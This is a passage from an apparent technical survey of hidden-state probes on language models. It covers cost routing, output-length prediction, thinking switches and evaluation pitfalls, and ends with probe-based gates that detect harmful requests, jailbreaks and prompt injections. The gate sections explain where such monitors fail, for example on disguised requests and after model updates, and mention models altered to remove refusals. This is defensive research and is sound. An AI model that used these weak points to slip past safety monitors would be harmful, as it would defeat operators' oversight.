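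The method saves little on two datasets, for different reasons. BigCodeBench problems require short functions of similar length, so even knowing every cost exactly would save only 10%, which is not significantly different from zero. On CodeContests, the possible saving is large and output length depends on the problem as strongly as on other datasets, but the probe explains only 35% to 52% of the variation in length. Adding the measured difficulty to the probe's prediction improved it markedly, which suggests that the scout cannot determine from these prompts how hard the problems are. Milios and Pal couldn't forecast either failure from how widely lengths and prices vary, so an operator has to measure the possible saving on a sample of its own queries.

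### How well any probe can predict length

Part of the "perfect" saving is out of reach because a model's answers to the same prompt differ in length. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, measured this by having Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 chat prompts 200 times. For a typical prompt, the standard deviation σ was about 15% of the mean length, and the lengths roughly followed a normal distribution. In that case, even a predictor that knows the mean exactly has an average absolute error of

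σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

This floor averaged 129.5 tokens across the prompts. The best of ten predictors had an error of 168 tokens, and nine of the ten, including a plain neural network and several much more elaborate designs, had errors of 193 or less. Better architectures could therefore reduce the error only a little on this dataset.

The floor is less of a problem for routing because the routing rule depends only on a query's expected cost. But it makes the comparison with perfect knowledge too strict. When Milios and Pal estimated costs from half of each problem's answers and measured them on the other half, the possible saving fell from 46% to 41% on LiveCodeBench and from 30% to 20% on AIME.

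### Serving short answers first

Length predictions are also useful when there is only one model. A server can decode a limited number of requests at a time, and if it takes them in order of arrival, a few long answers can hold up many short ones. Running the requests with the least remaining work first reduces the average wait. A roughly correct ranking is enough, because mistaking a 50-token answer for a 60-token one hardly changes the order.

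*Don't Stop Me Now* (2025) proposed predicting the remaining length from the model's hidden states, updating the prediction after every output token. ALPS (Messenger, 2026), which Milios and Pal cite, also schedules requests by lengths predicted from activations. *LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) uses a true pre-generation probe, which reads the last prompt token at one late layer and predicts the square root of the answer's length. With Qwen3-8B, the probe has 4,097 parameters and runs on the CPU while the GPU finishes prefill. The scheduler estimates the remaining length by subtracting the tokens already written from the predicted total.

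Yan and colleagues measured latency on a stream of chat requests as the time from arrival to completion, divided by the number of output tokens. Latency averaged 251 milliseconds per token when requests were processed in order of arrival and 64 with the probe setting the order. It averaged 76 with the best competing predictor, a separate text model with 125 million parameters. Most of the improvement therefore came from reordering the requests, and a smaller part came from using a better predictor that uses less compute. Each result comes from a single run, and reordering made long requests wait longer.

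A change of language hurt the probe badly. After training on the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, its rank correlation with actual length was only 0.498 on non-English requests. But every finished answer provides a free length label, whereas a success label requires someone to grade the answer. Yan and colleagues use these labels to update the probe's weights θ after every eight completed requests:

θ_new = θ + G(y − Uθ)

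Here U contains the hidden states of the eight requests, y contains the square roots of their actual lengths, and Uθ gives the probe's predictions. The matrix G determines how far each error moves the weights, and these updates get smaller as data accumulates. The updates raised the correlation to 0.820.

Length predictions improve once the model starts answering. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that hidden states from the answer predicted total length better than those from the last prompt token. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to revise its reasoning, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In Yan and colleagues' tests, refreshing the prediction during decoding reduced its average error on one chat dataset from 155 to 142 tokens, but the extra computation made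 the average response 9% slower.

### Switching thinking on or off

In Milios and Pal's tests, thinking raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 3 to 22 percentage points and made its output 11 to 33 times as long. Length prediction helps less when the only choice is one model's effort level. For choices between GPT-OSS-20B's two effort levels, it saved 20% on LiveCodeBench, 17% on Omni-MATH and 9% on MMLU-Pro compared with using median prices. For GPT-OSS-120B, it saved 0%, 7% and 6%. The results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that success may also be harder to predict at high effort.

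In *Self-Route*, He, Ding and colleagues (2025) switch thinking on or off without a length estimate. A linear probe predicts the probability that the model would answer correctly without thinking, and the system turns thinking on if that probability is below a threshold. The probe is not strictly pre-generation, because the model first writes a brief plan, averaging 67 to 172 tokens depending on the dataset, and the probe reads the last token of that plan.

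With Qwen3-8B, the reported token use fell by 54% and average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.6%. The five datasets behind these averages look very different:

| Dataset | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy with the switch | Tokens saved against always thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 96.5% | 94.3% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.4% | 95.7% | 94.4% | 68% |
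| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.5% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 11% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 7% |

The 54% saving weights each dataset by its size, so the large, easy ones dominate it, while the accuracy average counts all five equally. If both are weighted equally across datasets, the switch saves 23% of the tokens and lowers accuracy by 1.9 points. The token counts also appear to leave out the plan, and including it would reduce the 54% by a few points.

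On GPQA Diamond, thinking raises accuracy by only 7 points, yet the switch still uses 89% of the tokens that constant thinking would. Thinking does not fix most of the questions the model gets wrong without it, and the probe, which predicts only success without thinking, cannot distinguish these from the ones that thinking would fix. A second probe that predicts success with thinking would let the system compare the model's chances with and without it.

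The probe's training problems need to cover the whole range of difficulty. He et al. retrained the probe on GSM8K alone, whose problems are nearly all easy for these models. The retrained switch left thinking off too often, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 33.3%.

### Dividing attempts among questions

Before reasoning models became common, a standard way to spend more computation was to generate several answers and let a checker pick the best. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, asked how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability λ, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of b attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − λ)^b. The b-th attempt therefore adds

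λ(1 − λ)^(b−1)

For three questions with different values of λ, the gains are:

| Chance per attempt | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The best policy gives each attempt to the question where it most raises the chance of a solution. With six attempts in total, the easy question gets two, the middle one gets four and the hardest gets none. This solves 1.75 of the three questions on average, compared with 1.54 when each question gets two attempts.

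The method is sensitive to small errors in λ. If the predictor gives an impossible question a 1% chance of success, the expected gain from each further attempt stays near 0.01 for many attempts, while the gain for a question with a 50% chance drops to 0.008 by the seventh attempt. The method then spends attempts on the impossible question that could have gone to one the model could solve. This happened in Damani and colleagues' programming test, where half of the problems had a success rate of zero and a small neural network predicted λ from the model's hidden states. With large budgets, their method did worse than giving every problem the same number of attempts. A second version, which grouped problems with similar predictions and gave each group one budget, put the impossible problems in with the nearly impossible ones and beat equal division at every budget.

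On mathematics, with budgets of eight or more attempts per problem, the method matched the results of dividing attempts equally while using 25% to 50% fewer of them. The predictor was a fine-tuned copy of the model rather than a probe on a frozen one. Damani and colleagues assumed a perfect checker, so a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. A real checker will sometimes pick a wrong answer, which makes extra attempts less valuable. On ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the answers, the method used at most 10% fewer attempts.

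### Deciding whether to retrieve

Gottesman and Geva suggest fetching documents when a probe's score is low, but this has the same problem seen on GPQA Diamond. A low score means that the model probably lacks the fact, but not that a search will find it. To train a probe to predict how much documents help, an operator would have to run the model on each training question with and without documents and use the difference as the label.

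In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) define their labels this way for the related choice of whether a model should read a whole document or only passages found by a search. The label is "whole document" only if reading it all gives a better answer. When the two do equally well, they choose the search, which uses less computation.

A prompted language model makes the decision instead of a probe. This router receives the question, some facts about the document, such as its type and length, and a short excerpt from its beginning. It then reasons through a list of guidelines before choosing. In one comparison, the guidelines raised the share of correct choices from about 53% to 70%. The router writes about 650 tokens per decision, which costs $1.07 per 1,000 decisions with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and $0.16 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate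 larger ones. Reading a 100,000-token document costs about $28 per 1,000 queries, so even the expensive router adds little to the total cost, although the user has to wait while it writes.

A probe could avoid that wait, but only if it runs on the same short description. Prefill accounts for most of the computation needed to use a whole document, so a probe at the end of the full prompt would give its score only after that computation was done.

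Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state to study the routers rather than to make decisions. The probes identified the better choice in 40% to 64% of cases, with the highest figures for routers that used the guidelines. Accuracy is not very informative here because one choice is better more often than the other. When models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters answered the questions, always searching would have been right 64% to 82% of the time.

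## Do the routing savings survive fair comparison?

The size of a saving depends on what the operator would have used instead of the router. Varshney and colleagues report a 74% saving for their frontier pool relative to its most expensive model, which few operators would use for every query. They make other comparisons in the appendix, using the pool's 1,469 test questions, on which the router cost $40.14 and got 76.0% right.

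| Alternative to the router | Cost | Saving from the router | Router's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model | – | 74.3% | – |
| Most accurate single model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | $81.79 | 50.9% | 10.6 points |
| Router that reads only text | $44.51 | 9.8% | 5.9 points |

The 74.3% may come from a slightly different setting of the router. The text router in the last row got 70.1% right, but another text router in the paper got 73.7%. The hidden-state router was 2.6 points more accurate than this stronger text router and cost about 16% less, judging by how much each saved against the most expensive model. The two routers' best accuracies did not differ significantly in the small and mixed pools. But across the whole range of cost settings, the hidden-state router had the better trade-off between accuracy and cost in all three pools.

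### One cheap, accurate model

The hardest baseline for a router to beat is often a cheap model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Varshney and colleagues don't list what each model costs, but Milios and Pal do. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B at high effort solved 89.5% of the problems at $3.73 per 1,000 calls, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.3% at $0.90. Switching from GPT-OSS-120B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash saves 76% without a router. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate candidate on five of the nine datasets and within 1.6 points of the best on the other four.

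At its most accurate setting, Milios and Pal's router was 0.2 to 2.7 points less accurate than the best candidate model on seven datasets, tied it on AIME and beat it by 2.0 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Where the router matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy, it cost at least as much as that model. It saved money only when the operator accepted lower accuracy. Giving up five points saved 15% to 40% on six datasets.

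The router looks better in a pool without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it matched Nemotron-3-Super-120B's 85.2% accuracy on LiveCodeBench at 65% lower cost. But this saving isn't evidence that the router chose well. Nemotron cost $6.60 per 1,000 calls, and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort was both cheaper and more accurate. Based on the paper's averages, splitting the problems at random between GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high effort would also have reached 85.2%, at roughly 70% lower cost than Nemotron.

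### A random mix at the same cost

Random splitting is a useful baseline because it trades accuracy for cost without knowing anything about the query. Suppose an operator sends 60% of the LiveCodeBench problems to GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort (82.1% right, $0.64 per 1,000 calls) and the rest to GPT-OSS-20B at low effort (51.8%, $0.13). The expected results are

accuracy = 0.6 × 82.1% + 0.4 × 51.8% = 70.0%

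cost = 0.6 × $0.64 + 0.4 × $0.13 = $0.44

This mix is more accurate and cheaper than GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, one of the pool's five candidates, which got 68.2% right for $0.65. A router has to beat the best mix available at each cost.

At equal accuracy, Milios and Pal's router cost 15% to 47% less than the best random mix of models on six datasets. It tied with the mix on the other three, APPS, BigCodeBench and CodeContests. On APPS and CodeContests, the length probe had made the router 17% and 9% cheaper than one that used median prices, but this only brought it level with random choice.

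The length probe also mattered on some datasets where routing worked. On MMLU-Pro and AIME, a router that used the same success predictions but median prices did not beat the random mix.

### A text model of the same size

A hidden-state probe may beat a text classifier only because its encoder is larger. To test this, Milios and Pal built a second router on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a text-embedding model as large as their scout. The table gives the results of this comparison and of a test in which they fixed the router's settings in advance.

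| Dataset | Against the random mix | Cost saved against the text router | AUROC for success: text / scout | Average miss of the accuracy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Wins | 12.0% | 0.75 / 0.83 | 2.6 points |
| Omni-MATH | Wins | 18.5% | 0.73 / 0.83 | 5.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Wins | 12.6% | 0.64 / 0.72 | 2.3 |
| AIME | Wins | 6.8% | 0.65 / 0.78 | 4.6 |
| SuperGPQA | Wins | 7.0% | 0.54 / 0.57 | 2.5 |
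| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Wins | 8.4% | 0.76 / 0.79 | 2.2 |
| APPS | Ties | 5.0% | 0.75 / 0.84 | 3.6 |
| BigCodeBench | Ties | 4.3% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.2 |
| CodeContests | Ties | −4.7% | 0.65 / 0.74 | 5.6 |

The scout's hidden states predicted success better on every dataset. The savings in the first four rows are statistically significant, but the text router's lead on CodeContests is not. Size therefore doesn't explain the scout's advantage. However, a saving of 7% to 19% over a good text router is much smaller than the headline figures in this field.

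### Settings fixed in advance

Most of these savings come from comparing the settings that performed best on the test data. Milios and Pal therefore also chose V, the value of a correct answer, using separate calibration problems. For each of ten accuracy targets, they took the cheapest V that reached the target on the calibration problems and applied it once to the test set.

On the six datasets where routing beat the random mix, accuracy differed from its target by 2.2 to 5.3 points on average. Small calibration sets probably explain part of this, since Omni-MATH and CodeContests had the fewest calibration problems (75 and 86) and the largest differences. An operator who has promised a certain accuracy would need more calibration data or a safety margin.

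The cost results held up better. On the same six datasets, the router cost only 1% to 3% more than its own best setting would have cost at the same accuracy. It saved 20% to 38% compared with the median-price router. These savings are larger than in the main tests, mainly because the median-price router lost more when its settings also had to be fixed in advance.

### Do routers only recognise the dataset?

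A router could do well just by recognising a query's task type. For example, it could send all programming problems to one model and all history questions to another, without estimating whether any particular question is hard. A fixed assignment of task types to models would do the same job more simply.

Two studies from 2026 support this objection. LLMRouterBench, published in January, is a large benchmark that also supplied the data for Varshney and colleagues' frontier and small pools. According to Milios and Pal, it found that routers come close to an oracle that assigns each dataset its best model, and it attributed much of their gain to broad differences between domains. Hossen and colleagues add that several sophisticated routers in the benchmark did not consistently beat simple baselines. The second study is Lee's *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, which found, according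 to Milios and Pal, that assigning a fixed model to each task type closed most of the gap to a query-by-query oracle on a small benchmark.

Milios and Pal's own accuracy figures fit the objection too. Picking the most accurate candidate for each dataset would have matched or beaten their router's best accuracy on eight of nine datasets. (This slightly flatters the fixed assignment, because it picks the winners with the test results in hand.)

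When datasets are pooled, a score can also reach a high AUROC just by identifying which dataset each question came from. Suppose a test set draws equally on two datasets, and a model gets 90% of one and 45% of the other right. A score that identifies only the dataset would have an AUROC of 0.76, although it could not rank questions within either dataset. The gap was similar in the mixed pool, where Varshney and colleagues' router got 89% of MMLU-Pro's humanities and social science questions right, but only 44% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

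The best reply is that routers also achieve savings within single datasets. There, a fixed assignment by dataset can only send every question to the same model or split the questions among models at random, and Milios and Pal's router beat the best random split on six datasets. Some of these datasets contain several types of task, however, so the router may only be separating task types. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 23 types, each with its own fixed instructions, and a text-only length predictor saved as much there as the probe did. This explanation is less plausible for LiveCodeBench or AIME, where the problems are much more alike.

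The evidence against this objection is stronger for cost than for correctness. On MMLU-Pro, pricing questions by subject and measured difficulty saved less than 4% compared with median prices, while the length probe saved 29%. In mixed traffic, the length probe also saved money compared with a router given each query's dataset. But the objection is about which model answers correctly, and on MMLU-Pro and AIME the success probes beat a random mix only when combined with the length probe. An operator should first work out the best fixed assignment for its own traffic. If a router barely improves on that, a simple task classifier is enough.

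### What a router's score measures

Even with a fair baseline, a routed system's accuracy can be a misleading measure of its router. Wu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that this accuracy depends on both the router's skill and the strength of the large model. A better large model raises the score of every router, including a random one. Their evaluation framework, RouterXBench, measures the router's skill separately, as the AUROC for predicting the small model's errors.

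It then describes how accuracy changes with the share of queries sent to the large model. One measure averages accuracy over low shares, for operators on a tight budget, and another covers the middle range. The third is for operators who need high accuracy. It starts from a target

accuracy = A_small + ρ·(A_large − A_small)

where A_small and A_large are the two models' accuracies and ρ is the part of the gap to recover. The measure is 1 minus the average share of queries the router must escalate to reach a chosen range of ρ. Suppose the models score 60% and 80% and ρ runs from 0.8 to 1, so the target range is 76% to 80%. Random routing recovers half of the gap by escalating half of the queries, so it needs shares of 80% to 100% and scores 0.1. A router that needs only 50% to 70% scores 0.4.

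On the types of task it was trained on, Wu and colleagues' own probe had a mean AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.595 for a classifier on text embeddings and 0.573 for semantic entropy. Asking the model and three measures based on its output probabilities scored 0.49 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The probe's advantage in accuracy was much smaller. When few queries were escalated, the system using the probe got 78.0% right, and those using the other six methods got 75.3% to 76.1%.

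### Five ways to be misled

In October 2026, Pishehvar and colleagues published a list of evaluation errors, including several they had made themselves. The first error is failing to state what a signal predicts. Wu and colleagues' AUROC, for example, covers all of the small model's errors, including those the large model would repeat. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but its AUROCs for errors that the large model would fix were only 0.613 and 0.666.

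A second error is to leave out a difficulty baseline. Scoring each problem by its number of digits times its number of operations, which a short program can read from the question, gave 0.839 and 0.830, compared with the earlier figures of 0.830 and 0.867. Generating ten answers per problem had therefore added little or nothing. On GSM8K, semantic entropy did beat a difficulty baseline. It reached 0.871, compared with 0.649 for the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a real router wouldn't have.

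Escalation helps mainly with problems of medium difficulty, so a baseline that ranks problems by difficulty puts the wrong ones at the top. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore add a second baseline, which scores each problem by how often escalation helped on others of similar difficulty, and they require a signal to beat the better of the two.

A third error is to use a benchmark that leaves a router almost no room to beat the large model's accuracy. Only the small model was right on 2.1% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 8.8% of the GSM8K problems. In a small trial on PopQA, there were no questions that only the small model got right, and both models failed on 72%. This limits only the gain in accuracy, and routing may still save money.

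Researchers can also hide the cost of the signal. If the small model writes k answers to every query, the router escalates a share r, and a large-model answer costs γ times a small one, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

k + r·γ < γ, or γ > k/(1 − r)

If the small model generates ten answers per query and 56% of queries are escalated, routing breaks even only when the large model costs about 23 times as much as the small one. Judging by parameter counts, it cost only 12 times as much in this study, so routing would have cost 39% more than using the large model for everything. Reducing the number of samples to five made routing slightly cheaper than the large model and still more accurate. A pre-generation probe avoids this problem because it needs one prefill instead of several complete answers.

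The last error is to generalise from one benchmark. Pishehvar and colleagues tried predicting the large model's success from its results on similar past questions. The AUROC was 0.908 on the arithmetic problems but 0.518 on GSM8K. Similar-looking questions in the arithmetic set were almost always equally hard, so the method was just looking up difficulty. The researchers noticed this before running the GSM8K test and correctly predicted that performance would fall sharply.

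Their own test of a hidden-state probe would not pass these checks. It used 72 synthetic arithmetic problems, with only 26 held out for testing. Adding the probe to semantic entropy and tuning it raised the AUROC for useful escalations from 0.733 to 0.895. Routed accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, or from 15 correct answers to 16. The paper reports no difficulty baseline for this test, although a simple count of digits and operations had matched semantic entropy on the other arithmetic set. The researchers also appear to have chosen which version of the signal to use by comparing scores on the same 26 problems.

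### Who gets the worse answers

An average saving doesn't show which users get worse answers as a result. Hossen and colleagues studied this with small and large versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, on three multiple-choice tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Their routing signal is the small model's confidence in its answer, so the results don't show how the losses would be distributed with a hidden-state probe.

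They escalated the least confident half of the queries. Random escalation would recover about half of the accuracy gap between the two models. Escalating by confidence recovered 55% to 68% of it on reading comprehension and 57% to 88% on topic classification, depending on the model family. On the knowledge and reasoning questions it recovered 41% to 63%, and was significantly better than random only for Llama. Compared with always using the large model, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points on reading comprehension, but only 3 to 6 points on knowledge and reasoning, where the large models weren't much better than the small ones. So users may lose the most accuracy on a task that the router handles fairly well.

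Ranking all queries together also gave the languages unequal access to the large model. The gap in escalation rates between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. Hossen and colleagues compared this approach with escalating the least confident half of queries within each language. The table averages the results over all tasks and model families.

| Language | Share escalated with one ranking | Accuracy with one ranking | Accuracy with equal shares |
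|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English lost the most from the single ranking, although its answers were still the best. It was escalated least in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

Giving each language an equal share of escalations to the large model made no significant difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, and it didn't make accuracy equal across languages. With Qwen3 on reading comprehension, accuracy in the worst-served language fell from 58.1% to 56.3%, because some escalations moved to languages where the small model was already more accurate. An operator therefore has to decide whether it wants equal access to the large model or more equal accuracy, and measure both for each language.

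## Can harmful requests be blocked from the prompt alone?

A prompt gate determines whether the model should answer a request. At the end of prefill, it compares a probe's harm score with a threshold. A request that scores above the threshold gets a fixed refusal or goes to a slower check.

### How a gate differs from the model's own refusal

Developers already train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. The model writes a refusal token by token, like any other answer, and the operator can't make refusals more or less likely without changing the prompt or the model. A gate works outside the model, so the operator can move its threshold at any time. It can also stop a request that the model would have answered, if the hidden states still carry information about the harm.

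*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their hidden states. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's internal assessment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two directions in GPT-OSS and found a cosine of 0.16 between them, or an angle of about 81 degrees.

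*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested the separation differently, by including versions of four small models that other developers had modified to suppress refusals by removing the refusal direction. Probes detected harmful requests as well in these versions as in the original models, with AUROCs differing by no more than 0.003.

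In practice, the two signals still tend to rise together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* sets a threshold on the refusal direction that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded. In one test condition, 94% of the requests that the model refused scored above this threshold, compared with 27% of those it answered. The harm direction separated refused and answered requests in much the same way. As with abstention, a gate is useful only for what it adds to the model's own behavior, and these results suggest that it may mainly catch requests the model would have refused anyway.

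### Reading the last prompt token

Llorente-Saguer fitted each probe on just 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompt does, so a rule that checked only for final punctuation could separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation from all prompts.

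The test used 670 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones. Of the harmful requests, 300 came from two datasets that were not used in the fitting. A third of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

In the study, a probe caught 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The probe pools over the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each hidden-state entry across all tokens. Reading only the last token worked better on the four instruction-tuned models, but only when the prompt was in the model's chat template. The last-token probe caught 90.8% with the template and 69.3% without it, while the pooled probe caught 81.3% on the same four models. The signal may be clearer at the template's closing tokens because instruction-tuned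 models have learned to start their answers from them.

Llorente-Saguer also tested three guard models on the same prompts. Guard models are separate language models trained to label text as harmful or harmless.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
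| Last-token probe (mean of four models) | 0.993 | 90.8% |
| Pooled probe (mean of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

A linear probe on a model with about a billion parameters comes close to Llama Guard 3 and does much better than ShieldGemma. It does much worse than WildGuard, which missed 1 harmful request in 250, while the last-token probe missed 1 in 11. The figures are also rather fragile, because Llorente-Saguer set the thresholds on the test data, and at a 1% false positive rate only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts lie above the threshold.

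The last token's success here seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' results, in which a last-token probe was consistently poor at recognising high-stakes conversations. The inputs probably explain the difference, because Llorente-Saguer's prompts were single, short requests in English, so a last-token probe had little to miss. The two ways of reading the prompt also recover different signals, since their harm directions lay about 73 degrees apart. An operator should therefore refit a probe after changing how it reads the prompt.

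Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used a more flexible probe, a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters. It reads the last token at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful cases caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of other classifiers |
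|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% | – |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% | 76.8% to 81.9% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 71.8% to 89.9% |

The comparison is biased towards the probe because Khatri and colleagues trained and tested it on the same datasets, but took the other classifiers' scores from earlier papers. An F1 score in the eighties is also too low for a gate on ordinary traffic. If half of the AEGIS prompts were harmful, the precision and recall in the table would mean that the probe flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

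### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Most false alarms come from harmless requests that sound harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four models using the average hidden state of the last eight prompt tokens. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of a set of benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. They caught 59% to 81% of that benchmark's harmful prompts. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found a similar pattern with last-token probes on three models. Those probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests and flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

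A probe could behave like this if it mainly detected alarming words. To test that possibility, Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same vocabulary, and tested them on types of prompt excluded from training. The probes' AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The hidden states contain information beyond the vocabulary, but how much depends heavily on the test set.

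*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) is more optimistic. Its detector uses only the signs of the entries in the last prompt token's hidden state and needs no training. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on eight models, and 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of them when the harmless prompts contained alarming words. The researchers conclude that the hidden state reveals intent, not just alarming words. Given Tsatsos's results, that conclusion would need testing on a second set of look-alike prompts from another source.

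The same shift between datasets also makes thresholds unreliable. When Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, which received lower scores.

Updating the model can cause similar problems. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and applied them unchanged to successors of those models, both instruction-tuned chat models and reasoning models trained on another model's reasoning. The AUROCs on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.053 and mostly improved. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the reasoning models, compared with 29–42% in the base models. Llorente-Saguer found a worse case in Gemma 3, where a probe from the base model caught 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-tuned version at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75.1%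 for a newly fitted probe.

Last-token probes are also weaker when users disguise their requests. In Doda's tests, detection fell from about 95% to between 64% and 87%, depending on the model. Signs of harm were often still present at earlier tokens, but using the highest score from any token also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. Modelling how the hidden states change across the user's message caught at least 97% of the disguised requests and reduced false alarms on XSTest to between 6% and 15%. Doda presents this method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defence.

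### Asking the model to classify the request

For routing, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues got better predictions by training an extra token that the classifier reads after the prompt. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) instead add a 29-token instruction in ordinary text after the user's message, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the last token of this instruction, and the model never writes the classification.

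David and Fomin tested the method on benchmarks that the probe had not seen in training. Nine of the 13 benchmarks contain malicious prompts, including harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). For each of the nine, they trained the probe on the other benchmarks and compared its scores for the malicious prompts with those for a shared pool of harmless ones. In another version, the instruction was to choose between two meaningless labels, A and B. The table averages the results over the nine benchmarks.

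| Model | AUROC without / with the instruction | Caught at 1% false positives, no instruction | Labels A and B | Labels "malicious" and "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.897 / 0.936 | 30.9% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.917 / 0.949 | 17.8% | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.942 / 0.947 | 30.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones in Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the ranking improves because the model is asked to classify. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the wording mattered a great deal in Llama, where the meaningless labels did worse than no instruction. In Gemma, part of the gain comes from adding any text, since an instruction just to read the message carefully raised detection by 17 points. The benefit for Qwen was small and uneven, and on one set of prompt injections detection fell from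 14.9% to 0.5%.

The instruction is also useful for probes that pool over all tokens, not just last-token probes. David and Fomin tried it with four kinds, and some form of added text improved AUROC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and wording.

Even with the instruction, these probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate was much higher, at 90.8%, in Llorente-Saguer's test, where both the training and the test requests were plain harmful instructions. An operator who expects unfamiliar kinds of attack should plan for a detection rate closer to David and Fomin's.

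The instruction adds little computation, mostly from processing its 29 tokens. Like the extra token used in routing, it doesn't change the prompt's keys and values, so the system can delete the instruction's entries from the cache after getting the probe's score and answer without processing the prompt again.

Processing the instruction's 29 tokens adds about 29% to the prefill work for a 100-token prompt, 3% for 1,000 tokens and 0.03% for 100,000. In the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which caches 320 kibibytes per token, the instruction would take up about 9 mebibytes until the system deletes it. David and Fomin give a figure of a few megabytes for their smaller models. The model can process all 29 tokens in parallel, so the delay should be much shorter than the time needed to generate 29 tokens. However, David and Fomin cite earlier work for the claim that the overhead is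 negligible and did not measure it themselves.

### Google DeepMind's gate for cyber misuse

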